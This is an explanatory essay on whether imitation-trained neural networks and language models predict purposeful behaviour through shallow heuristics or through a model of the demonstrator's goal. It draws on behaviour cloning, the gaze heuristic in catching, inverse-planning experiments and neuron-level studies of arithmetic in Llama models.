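# Do imitation-trained AI systems copy purposeful behaviour through shallow heuristics or through a model of the goal?

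## What is the shallow-heuristic hypothesis about imitators?

In imitation learning, a neural network (the imitator) learns from recordings of a person, program or robot (the demonstrator) doing a task. It learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the aim is to replicate the demonstrator's behaviour and not, in general, to outperform it. Large language models also start out as imitators. Their demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text, and each action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

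The shallow-heuristic hypothesis is that imitators mostly learn regularities in the demonstrators' actions rather than the goals behind them. Most demonstrators have a goal, such as winning a chess game or making dinner, but the recordings contain only what they did. A network could predict those actions well by learning either the goal or many regularities in the actions themselves.

### What training asks for

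The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The network, written π with adjustable numbers θ, gives a probability to each possible action. Training then lowers the average penalty

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where N is the number of examples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives this negative log-likelihood as the objective for any imitator that outputs probabilities. If the network gave the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that example is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. After each batch of examples the training program shifts θ a little in whatever direction makes the penalty smaller. Next-token prediction uses the same formula, with the text so far as *s* and the token that followed as *a*.

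No term in the formula stands for a goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines behaviour cloning as learning a mapping from situations to actions without explicitly modelling the reward function, which represents numerically what the demonstrator is trying to get. Inverse reinforcement learning, another branch of imitation learning, does model the reward function explicitly, because engineers design it to. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, the system first learns a reward function from the demonstrations and then finds actions that score well on it. Behaviour cloning instead assumes that the right action can be read directly off the demonstrations, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. If a cloned network does develop a model of the goal, it does so because the model helped to lower the penalty.

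Using cues other than the goal can also lower the penalty. Suppose the recordings show a cook making pasta, and the network has to predict when she will reach for the salt. Steam above the pot, the packet of pasta on the counter and the fact that she filled the pot five minutes ago all predict it. What she wants for dinner does too, but it may add nothing to the other cues in these recordings. Training strengthens the network's reliance on each cue in proportion to how much it helps and how easily the network can learn it.

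The penalty also applies only within the training distribution, the range of situations the examples come from. An imitator's own mistakes can take it outside that range, so, as *Physical AI* warns, low imitation error does not guarantee success once the network acts on its own.

### Two hypotheses about what the network learns

A heuristic here means a narrow rule that responds to a local pattern in the input and makes some outputs more likely, without working out the whole task. A bag of heuristics is a large number of these rules whose contributions add up to the output, with no single procedure organising them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use the phrase in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* for what they found when language models complete sums such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that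 range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No neuron carries out the subtraction, but these neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

Purposeful behaviour can rest on rules of this sort in people as well, and catching a ball is the best-studied case. An outfielder sees a high ball and arrives where it comes down, so it is tempting to suppose that he has calculated the landing point. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, quotes Richard Dawkins's remark that the player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, and offers a much cheaper explanation, the gaze heuristic. The player fixes his eyes on the ball, runs, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. (This works once the ball is high in the air. Earlier in the flight he has to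 run so that its image rises at a constant rate.)

If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, a ball that will land at his feet after T seconds is at height ½g·t(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Its horizontal distance from him is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. The tangent of his gaze angle is the height divided by the distance, or gt/2v, which rises at a constant rate. The rise slows down if the ball is going to drop in front of him and speeds up if it is going over his head. A runner who keeps the rate constant will meet the ball without ever estimating where it is going.

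Skilled catchers do run this way. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six players as a bowling machine 45 metres away fired about fifty balls at each of them. The players kept the acceleration of that tangent close to zero, which brought them to the ball even though air resistance bent its path. They ran through the landing spot as the ball arrived, instead of getting there early and waiting. When the machine sent the ball up more steeply, giving a fielder more time to cover a similar distance, he ran more slowly, which would be an odd risk if he knew where the ball would land. The rule "keep the angle steady" is a simplification. In a later version, described by McLeod, Reed and Dienes in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, the angle keeps rising at a decreasing rate (as it must if its tangent climbs steadily),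 and a separate rule governs sideways movement.

A network trained on film of these players, with the gaze angle as input and the change of pace as output, could predict every stride from the same rule. It would then copy how a fielder runs without representing where the ball will land or the fielder's goal of catching it.

The rival account is goal-based prediction, in which the imitator infers the outcome the demonstrator seeks and predicts actions that would achieve it. This requires a goal model, an internal variable that represents that outcome and that the network combines with information about what leads to what. People make this kind of prediction when they watch a cook who is salting water open an empty salt jar. They expect her to look in the cupboard, or think she might crumble in a stock cube or knock on the neighbour's door. These actions don't resemble each other or reaching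 for the jar, and are related only because each is a way to get salt into the water.

The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour as long as the jar is full, which is the main difficulty in choosing between them. The training objective alone does not determine which one a system learns, because both heuristics and a goal model can achieve a low penalty. Some people nevertheless argue that a good enough predictor of purposeful behaviour must eventually learn a model of the goal.

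### What "shallow" claims

"Shallow" here describes a rule's limited reach and isn't meant as an insult. A shallow rule responds to something local. In chess, for example, a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) is often a good move, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network could learn to play forks purely from what they look like on the board. A shallow rule is also bound to contexts like the ones that produced it, and other parts of the network cannot reuse what it encodes. The rule "reach for the salt when the water steams" doesn't help predict what a cook will do when the gas goes out, whereas a model of the cook's goal would help predict both actions.

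By this measure, the gaze heuristic is only half shallow. It depends on a single visual cue, but it works for almost any trajectory, and versions of it work for other tasks. Gigerenzer describes hawks using one to catch prey and sailors using another to avoid collisions.

Under the shallow-heuristic hypothesis, imitators can still be competent, just as fielders who use a heuristic still catch the ball. Imitators also need not have stored their training data word for word. Nikankin and colleagues place their arithmetic models between a robust algorithm and memorisation. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 goes beyond memorisation because it applies to thousands of subtractions, whether or not they appeared in the training text.

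An imitator can also use both lookahead and a shallow heuristic, even in the same chess position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a chess network that in some puzzles looks ahead and computes the winning move in its middle layers, but then plays a safer move because a learned preference for quiet moves overrides it.

### Goal-tracking, look-ahead and goals of one's own

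The shallow-heuristic hypothesis is primarily the claim that an imitation-trained network does not track the demonstrator's goal. People who ask whether a network "has goals" may mean this kind of tracking, but they may also mean one of two other things. One is look-ahead, where internal computation about later steps affects the network's choice of the present one. The other is having a goal of its own, an outcome that its outputs steer towards regardless of whom it is copying. Evidence on either of these bears on the hypothesis only indirectly.

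*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates goal-directedness from far-sightedness. It counts a system as mechanistically goal-directed if the system can be divided into a goal and a process that pursues it. The definition leaves out far-sightedness because a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one may differ only in one number, the rate at which they discount later outcomes. The post also observes that a program that solves mazes might be running a good set of heuristics or a depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up. A commenter objected that two such programs would behave alike only in the mazes that somebody had tried. That seems right, and the difference in untried mazes is why experiments can tell the hypotheses apart.

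A system can have a goal variable and do little or no look-ahead. In goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, engineers give the imitator the goal as an extra input, and the network maps the situation and goal directly to an action. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) compared such an imitator with a system that plans, in an environment where the shortest paths curve around deadly hazards. The planner succeeded 84% of the time and the imitator 30%. The two systems differ in more than planning, so look-ahead may not explain the whole gap, but the result does show that a system can be given a goal and still often fail to reach it.

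Sometimes a network develops a goal variable that nobody built into it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, so it is not an imitator and has no demonstrator's goal to track. Eleven of the 128 channels in one of its layers tracked the position of the cheese, and the researchers could often send the network to a place they chose by changing just one of that layer's 32,768 activations. In some mazes, though, it headed for the top right corner, the region where the cheese had always been during training, regardless of the edit or the real cheese. If this network has goals of its own, they depend on the maze it is in. The study did not test for look-ahead, but the straight-line distance to the cheese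 helped to predict whether the network would go to it, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. That looks more like a response to how near the cheese appears than a calculated path.

Chess gives the opposite combination. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally pairs a neural network with a search program that tries out possible continuations. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, part of the network, the policy, learns to match how often the search visited each move, so it imitates a program. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and found that in certain positions the network still represents the move it should make two turns later, and that its current choice depends on that representation. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect as far as seven moves ahead, with large differences between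 positions. But the aim is the same in every game, so the network never has to work out what anybody wants.

A model can track a goal without sharing it. A language model that continues a story about a swindler may well represent internally that he is after a widow's savings, because this helps it predict what he says next. The model need not steer towards anyone losing money, and it may no longer represent the swindler's goal when it processes the next document.

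### Looking inside the network

Because behaviour often fits both hypotheses, much of the evidence comes from inside the networks. For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers have three common ways of working with them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, such as the position of the cheese or the next good chess move. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the network and the probe learn separately, so the probe's success does not show how the network reaches its own output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned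 to produce the answer itself. Researchers can check for this by retraining it on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise.

Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. Researchers run the network on one input, save part of its activity, and insert it while the network processes another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example inputs "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting activity from the Louvre sentence into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the patched part carries information about the landmark. Patching can show that the output depends on that part for the difference between these two inputs, but not whether the same holds for inputs unlike the ones tested. Researchers can test whether the part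 is necessary for a behaviour by inserting activity from an altered input into a normal run, or whether it is enough to restore the behaviour by doing the reverse.

Mini and colleagues used patching to check that their eleven channels carried the position of the cheese. They replaced the channels' activity with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the critical junction changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

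Ablation is the bluntest of the three. Researchers switch off part of the network, by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and see what gets worse. A drop in performance shows that the part contributed, but a part can contribute without its removal causing a drop, because another part may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that do this. Ablation results are especially hard to interpret for a bag of heuristics, where many rules push towards the same answer and removing one may do little damage. A small drop in accuracy can then mean either that the part was one rule among many or that it hardly mattered.

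## Must a good predictor of purposeful behaviour represent its purpose?

The argument that a goal model helps an imitator predict actions is mostly about compression. One goal can explain many actions, so a predictor that represents the goal has less to store. It can also predict actions in situations that the recordings don't include.

Suppose a town is a grid of 100 junctions joined by 180 blocks of street, and people walk to twenty different places in it. A table giving the right turn at every junction for every destination would have about 2,000 entries. A predictor could replace the table with a map of the 180 blocks, a method for finding short routes, and a guess about where each walker is going. A new shop would add another 100 entries to the table but only one label to the map. Closing a street would make many of the table's entries wrong but require only one correction to the map.

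### The formula, and a walker in a corridor

Goal-based prediction has a standard formula, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use in slightly different notation to model how people predict one another:

P(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) π(a | s, g).

Here *a* is the next action, *h* is what the person has done so far, *s* is the present situation, and *g* is a possible goal. Σ_g sums over all possible goals. P(g | h) is the probability that the person has goal *g*, given the history *h*. π(a | s, g) is the probability that somebody with goal *g* would take action *a* in situation *s*. (This π describes the person, whereas π_θ described the imitator's output.) The predictor works out what each goal would lead the person to do and weights the results by how likely each goal is.

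The predictor computes P(g | h) using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each goal, multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that goal, and rescales the results so they add to 1. All of its knowledge of cause and effect is in π(a | s, g).

Suppose a walker is in a long corridor with a red ball at the left end and a blue ball at the right end. He wants one of the balls, with probability 0.5 for each, and each step he takes is towards it with probability 0.9. Before he moves, the best prediction is 0.5 for each direction. If his first step is to the right, the probability that he wants the blue ball rises to 0.9, and the probability of another right step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second product is the probability that he wants the red ball and is about to make another mistake. After two right steps, the probability that he wants the blue ball is 0.81/0.82,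 or about 0.99, and the probability of a third right step is about 0.89.

A table with no balls in it gives the same numbers:

| Right steps minus left steps so far | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next step is to the right | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The table works because a left step and a right step cancel out as evidence, so a predictor only needs to store the difference between the numbers of left and right steps. When that difference is above 2, the prediction rises gradually towards 0.90 but never passes it, so a few more entries would be enough for a corridor of any length.

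Now the walker takes two steps to the right and then sees somebody swap the balls. He almost certainly wants the blue ball, which is now on the left, so the goal-based prediction of a right step falls to 0.11. The table's count is still 2, so its prediction stays at 0.89.

While the balls stay where they are, the two predictors have the same penalty on every recording. Accuracy on familiar data therefore can't reveal which of them a network has learned, however much of that data there is.

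A probe trained on the table's count would also find the walker's goal, even though the table makes no use of a goal. After three steps, the direction he has mostly taken points to the correct ball 97% of the time. The count contains everything the history reveals about the goal, so one could argue that it represents the goal. But the table doesn't connect the count to the positions of the balls, as a goal model would.

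A small change would fix the predictor. If the table counted steps towards the blue ball minus steps towards the red one, the same entries would give the probability of another step towards blue, and the predictor would only have to check which end the blue ball was at. This version has a goal model and still works when the balls are swapped.

### Predicting what people write

Most text is written by someone with a purpose. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models can therefore learn to infer writers' states of mind. A writer's beliefs and desires shape what they intend to communicate, and that intention produces the text. The model is trained only on the text, but the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions limit what can plausibly come next. For example, inferring what else the writer believes helps a model continue a sentence that begins "The best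 evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that".

Andreas claims that language models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claims that these representations then affect the prediction, much as an author's state of mind affects what the author writes.

To show how this could happen, Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each with ten statements. About a third of the authors believed one set of statements, A, and a third believed another set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles did not identify their authors, but a probe on the network's activity halfway through an article recovered the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average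 internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

The second step shows that the network's output depends on the inferred type, but this supports only half of the formula. The network has learned P(g | h), the inference from a history to its hidden cause. It doesn't need a π(a | s, g) that models the effects of actions, because these authors are only listing what they believe, not trying to bring anything about.

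Andreas's examples from real models also don't establish that the models represent a purpose. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron that predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. A reviewer means to convey an attitude to the product, but the network needs no plan to express that attitude. Other researchers asked language models questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The models may have represented an author who wants to inform people, or they may have matched the style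 of the prompt. The test looked only at the answers, which don't show which explanation is right. Andreas is modest about all this evidence, describing it as narrow slices of beliefs and intentions that are useful for specific tasks.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a predictor would need to know the speaker extraordinarily well to give the next word a 20% chance. The predictor also has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make, which the person doesn't have to do. In this respect it is like an actress who may be much cleverer than her character. Yudkowsky approvingly cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produce it. Those processes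 include the writer's goals.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows a limit of this argument. The internet probably has lists of numbers that are each the product of two primes, followed by those primes. A model that could factor the products would have a lower penalty on those pages, but Yudkowsky takes it as obvious that GPT won't learn to do this for large primes. So training won't necessarily produce an ability just because it would lower the penalty. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the argument shows only that the training task is prediction, while the title makes a claim about what the trained networks are. Others defended it as an argument about incentives, since training still rewards better prediction after a model reaches human ability. That reading seems right, but it doesn't settle how much any particular network will learn about goals.

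### Inverse planning against cues

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. On one account, called inverse planning, people who watch someone act run a model of planning in reverse to work out which goal would have made the actions sensible. This account leads to the formula above. The rival account is that people recognise goals from simple cues, such as the direction someone is moving.

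Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot, introduced as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with several inverse-planning models and with a heuristic that treats a goal as likely if the alien's last step was towards it. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the best planning model, which allowed the alien to change goals occasionally, and 0.96 with the heuristic.

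They nearly tied for the same reason as the two predictors in the corridor. On most paths, the alien's last step and its whole history point to the same goal. The difference came mainly from a small group of trials in which the wall had a gap. An alien that walked around the wall when the gap offered a shorter way to goal B was probably not going to B. People recognised this and rated goal A nearly twice as likely, even when the latest steps fitted both goals equally well. The heuristic rated the two goals about equally likely.

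In a later experiment, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A planning model that allowed for a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgements, against 0.54 for an extended version of the heuristic. To predict people's judgements, a model needed the right kind of goal as well as a way of planning. The planning model with changeable goals also had a correlation of only 0.54, and one with a single fixed goal had a correlation of −0.03.

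A cleaner test keeps the movements the same and changes the surroundings, as swapping the balls does. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) asked 20 people whether each of two moving dots was approaching or avoiding the other. In three of the mazes, the dots made identical movements and only the gaps in the walls differed. The answers from people and from the planning model changed with the gaps, while the cue-based model gave the same answer every time.

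Those cue-based models were very simple. The one in *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used ten visual cues, such as the distance to each object and how that distance was changing. It was fitted to people's judgements about whether a large agent wanted a flower, wanted a tree, or was trying to help or hinder a small agent. Overall, its judgements had a correlation of 0.77 with people's, compared with 0.83 for inverse planning. It did slightly better than inverse planning on the flower (0.85 vs 0.79) and the tree (0.90 vs 0.77). It did worse on helping (0.67 vs 0.86) and hindering (0.66 vs 0.81), where very different movements can serve the same goal. For example, the large agent can help by pushing the small one along, moving a boulder, or getting out of the way.

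The cue-based model also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted it to scenes in which no boulder moved and tested it on scenes in which one did, the correlation was 0.42, and in the other direction it was 0.36. An imitator that relied on cues should fail in the same way, although a network can learn many more cues than the ten the researchers picked.

Powers and Plaut (2018), in *Learning the goal-structure of actions in a connectionist network without inverse planning*, point out that inverse planning sums over a list of goals that somebody has to supply, and that it is unclear where people would get one. Their network had no such list and predicted movements from statistical regularities in what it had seen before. They compared its predictions with people's mouse movements in a trajectory-prediction task. Like the people, the network at first expected efficient movement and then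 adjusted quickly to the path it was observing. The adjustments showed that it was sensitive to sub-goals that nobody had given it. Plaut had earlier taken a similar approach with Botvinick in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, which modelled everyday sequences of actions with a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) instead of building in a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks.

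Powers and Plaut's result could mean that humanlike prediction doesn't need a goal model, or that their network formed something like one from the regularities. Comparing the network's predictions with people's can't show which is true, because both possibilities lead to the same predictions.

### When is a list of rules cheaper?

A good predictor does not have to represent a purpose if a list of rules predicts just as well. According to the compression argument, though, the list will usually be longer. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tested a similar idea. The researchers moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons and compared two descriptions of its path. One was a table giving the probability of each move based on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The other treated one of the balloons as the triangle's goal and assumed that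 the triangle usually took a shortest route to it. Each score below is the total penalty over the whole path, using the same kind of penalty as in training, so lower is better.

| Path | Table of reactions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
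| Random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The goal predicts the moves better than the table when the path leads to a destination. On the direct route, it makes the observed moves about 900 times more probable than the table does. For the path that changes target, the researchers used a version that allows the goal to switch. Without that, the goal's score was 92.1 and the table predicted better. The table also predicts much better when the triangle just repeats a reaction.

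This comparison favours the goal-based description, which was given a map of the grid and the best moves, because its score counts neither. A network has to learn the map and some method of finding routes from the same data as everything else, and a goal is of little use to it until it has both. Learning them may be worthwhile for predicting the whole town, with its twenty destinations, but for one commuter who passes the same twelve junctions every morning, the network has less to learn if it stores a table of twelve entries.

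A short description of a system also need not match what is inside it. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. "It wants to win" describes the network far more briefly than a list of its weights, yet the network is entirely reactive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that a compression test may count even a rock as an agent if it happens to block water in just the right place. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether we can use behaviour to distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

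Simplicity doesn't pick out the right goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions. A cook who salts the water may want it salty and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want it unsalted and reliably do the opposite of what would serve her. The two descriptions are about equally complex and predict exactly the same actions. On one of the simplest descriptions, she wants, in every situation, to do exactly what she does, which amounts to a table of actions. Pressure towards simplicity therefore can't by itself guarantee that a network will find the goal she actually has. The shortest account of her behaviour may still involve a goal, though, so this result doesn't refute the compression argument.

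The amount of training data also affects which mechanism a network learns. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied networks that first memorise their training examples and much later switch to a general rule, a change known as grokking. They trained these networks with a penalty on large weights, which favours whichever mechanism can give confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as examples are added, while a general rule requires the same weights however many there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore require smaller weights than the general rule. To test this, the researchers took networks that had already learned the general rule and continued training them on far fewer examples. The networks went back to memorising and did badly on new cases. Near the critical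 number, a network ended up in between, getting 83% of new cases right.

A bag of heuristics should need new rules only for new kinds of situation. A million recordings of the corridor would leave the table with the same few entries, so more data will favour a goal model only if the data is also more varied.

Even then, training may favour the goal model only slightly. Suppose that one prediction in a thousand comes just after somebody has swapped the balls. On those predictions, the table's average penalty is about 2.0 and the goal-based predictor's is about 0.35. Averaged over all predictions, the difference is less than 0.002, while the penalty that neither predictor can avoid is over 0.3. A network could lower its penalty more by improving almost anything else.

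Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested how the variety of training tasks affects what small transformers learn. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, the network is shown balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the next ball. It can learn the particular urns and infer which one the balls came from, or it can learn a general method, based on counting the balls so far, that works for any urn. Networks trained on few urns learned those urns, while networks trained on many learned the general method. With intermediate numbers of urns, networks often learned the general method first and lost it later in training, because knowing the urns fits the training data better. This took longer when there were more urns. The same pattern appeared in two other experiments, and a model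 based on a trade-off between accuracy and complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. Neither strategy is a goal model or a collection of heuristics, so the comparison is loose, but other experiments have also found that training on demonstrations of planning favours shortcuts.

A network may also have too few layers to plan, however varied its training data. Andreas points out that standard planning algorithms search through branching possibilities for as long as they need to, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't in general do. In the town, a network that worked outwards from the destination at one junction per layer would run out of layers on a long route. Yudkowsky notes that GPT-4 had perhaps 200 serial steps to predict each piece of a text that may have taken somebody hours to write. He takes this to show how hard the task is, but it is also a reason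 to expect approximations. Models can partly get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps, though Andreas notes that these use up space that could have held information about the person being predicted.

A network with too few layers to plan a route could still correctly infer that a walker is going to the church, then predict each turn with a rule such as "take the street that points most directly at the church tower". It would track the walker's goal but use a heuristic to get from the goal to the action. Its predictions would be good in most of the town but wrong wherever the street the rule picks is a dead end.

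## How do language models do arithmetic with many small rules?

Nikankin and colleagues traced real language models' answers to arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" to individual neurons. Their main example is Llama3-8B, a model Meta released in 2024, which gives the whole answer as one token and writes no working. They also studied the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic, so the models' methods come from predicting text.

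### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, followed by a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find which of these components matter for arithmetic. They replaced a component's activity on one problem with its activity on another, such as "21 + 17 =", and counted the component as important if this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely.

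Only a few attention heads mattered for the arithmetic. One copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the second number, and another copies the operator. Most of the neuron blocks mattered, and the later ones had their effect at the equals sign. A probe could read the answer there only from about halfway through the network onward, which suggests that the blocks from that point on produce it.

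To check that these components were enough, the researchers replaced the activity of every other component with its average over many arithmetic problems. They scored the result from 0 (every component averaged out) to 1 (the intact model), and the circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six attention heads, while multiplication needed twenty and reached only 0.90.

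A block's output is a sum over its neurons,

output = Σ hₙ vₙ,

where hₙ is how strongly neuron n responds to the input and vₙ is a fixed list of numbers, which can raise or lower the scores of particular answers. The researchers patched the neurons one at a time and found that few had much effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough to get the answers right. The operations share some of these neurons, but about 45% of the important ones for each operation are unique to it.

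### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how each important neuron responded to pairs of numbers up to 300. Many plots showed a simple pattern, and the researchers used these patterns to define five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the answer lies in some interval | the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | the answer is divisible by 8 |
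| Digit pattern | the digits of a number or the answer fit a template | the answer has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same | in subtraction, it favours 0 |
| Several answers (division only) | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared the problems that each neuron responded to most strongly with the problems that each type should respond to. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, it assigned the neuron to that type. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons fitted at least one type. Some of these neurons don't directly favour any answer. For example, a neuron that responds to the first number alone often adds information that later layers use.

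Many rules that each have a small effect can together single out one answer. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers with a 5 in the tens place. If each rule adds 2 to the scores of the numbers it favours, 158 scores 6 and no other number scores more than 4. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so 158 is about seven times as likely as a number that scores 4. In a real model, each rule may add much less to the score, but there are many more rules.

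### Switching the rules off

If the rules produce the answers, switching one off should lower the model's accuracy on the problems it applies to. For each rule, the researchers picked 100 problems it applied to and 100 it didn't, all of which the model had solved. They set that rule's neurons to zero. Accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on the others.

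Most answers stayed the same because other rules still supported them. Some rules also don't activate on certain problems they should apply to, so removing them doesn't affect those answers.

In the second ablation, the researchers used each problem's numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero. This is better evidence than the first ablation, because the researchers had to predict which neurons each problem depended on.

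In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B, the relevant neurons together pushed slightly less towards the correct number on the problems the model got wrong. Either some neurons didn't respond when they should have, or their outputs favoured that number only weakly. A shortage of applicable rules doesn't seem to be the cause, because the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average. The difference in push was small, so it may not explain every mistake.

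Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout its training, which let Nikankin and colleagues see when the heuristics appeared. They analysed copies from step 23,000, the earliest they examined that was reasonably good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would still be heuristics at the end of training supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The second ablation was also damaging at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of the sudden switch between methods that occurs in grokking, and they conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely.

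Pythia-6.9B is a weak example, though. It got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the answers were 0. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, and we can't rule out from Pythia's history that a better model learns something else.

### Adding on a clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. They propose that these models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number *a* is then represented by nine values: *a* itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T. They call this a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a line makes a helix.

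Adding 36 and 59 on the ten-step clock means starting at 6 and moving forward 9 steps, which ends at 5. On the hundred-step clock, it means starting at 36 and moving forward 59 steps to 95. The hundred-step clock would be enough if the network could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-step clock. A rough reading of the hundred-step clock ("about 95") and a clear reading of the ten-step clock ("ends in 5") together give the answer.

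In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. Neuron blocks 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. They call this procedure the Clock algorithm.

The evidence that GPT-J uses the helix comes from patching. The researchers ran the model on a problem with a different first number and inserted activity for the original number. Inserting the real activity raised the original answer's score by 8.34 in the best layer. Inserting a reconstruction from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

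They suspect that the blocks combine two helices into one using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation. The evidence for a helix representing the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use other methods as well.

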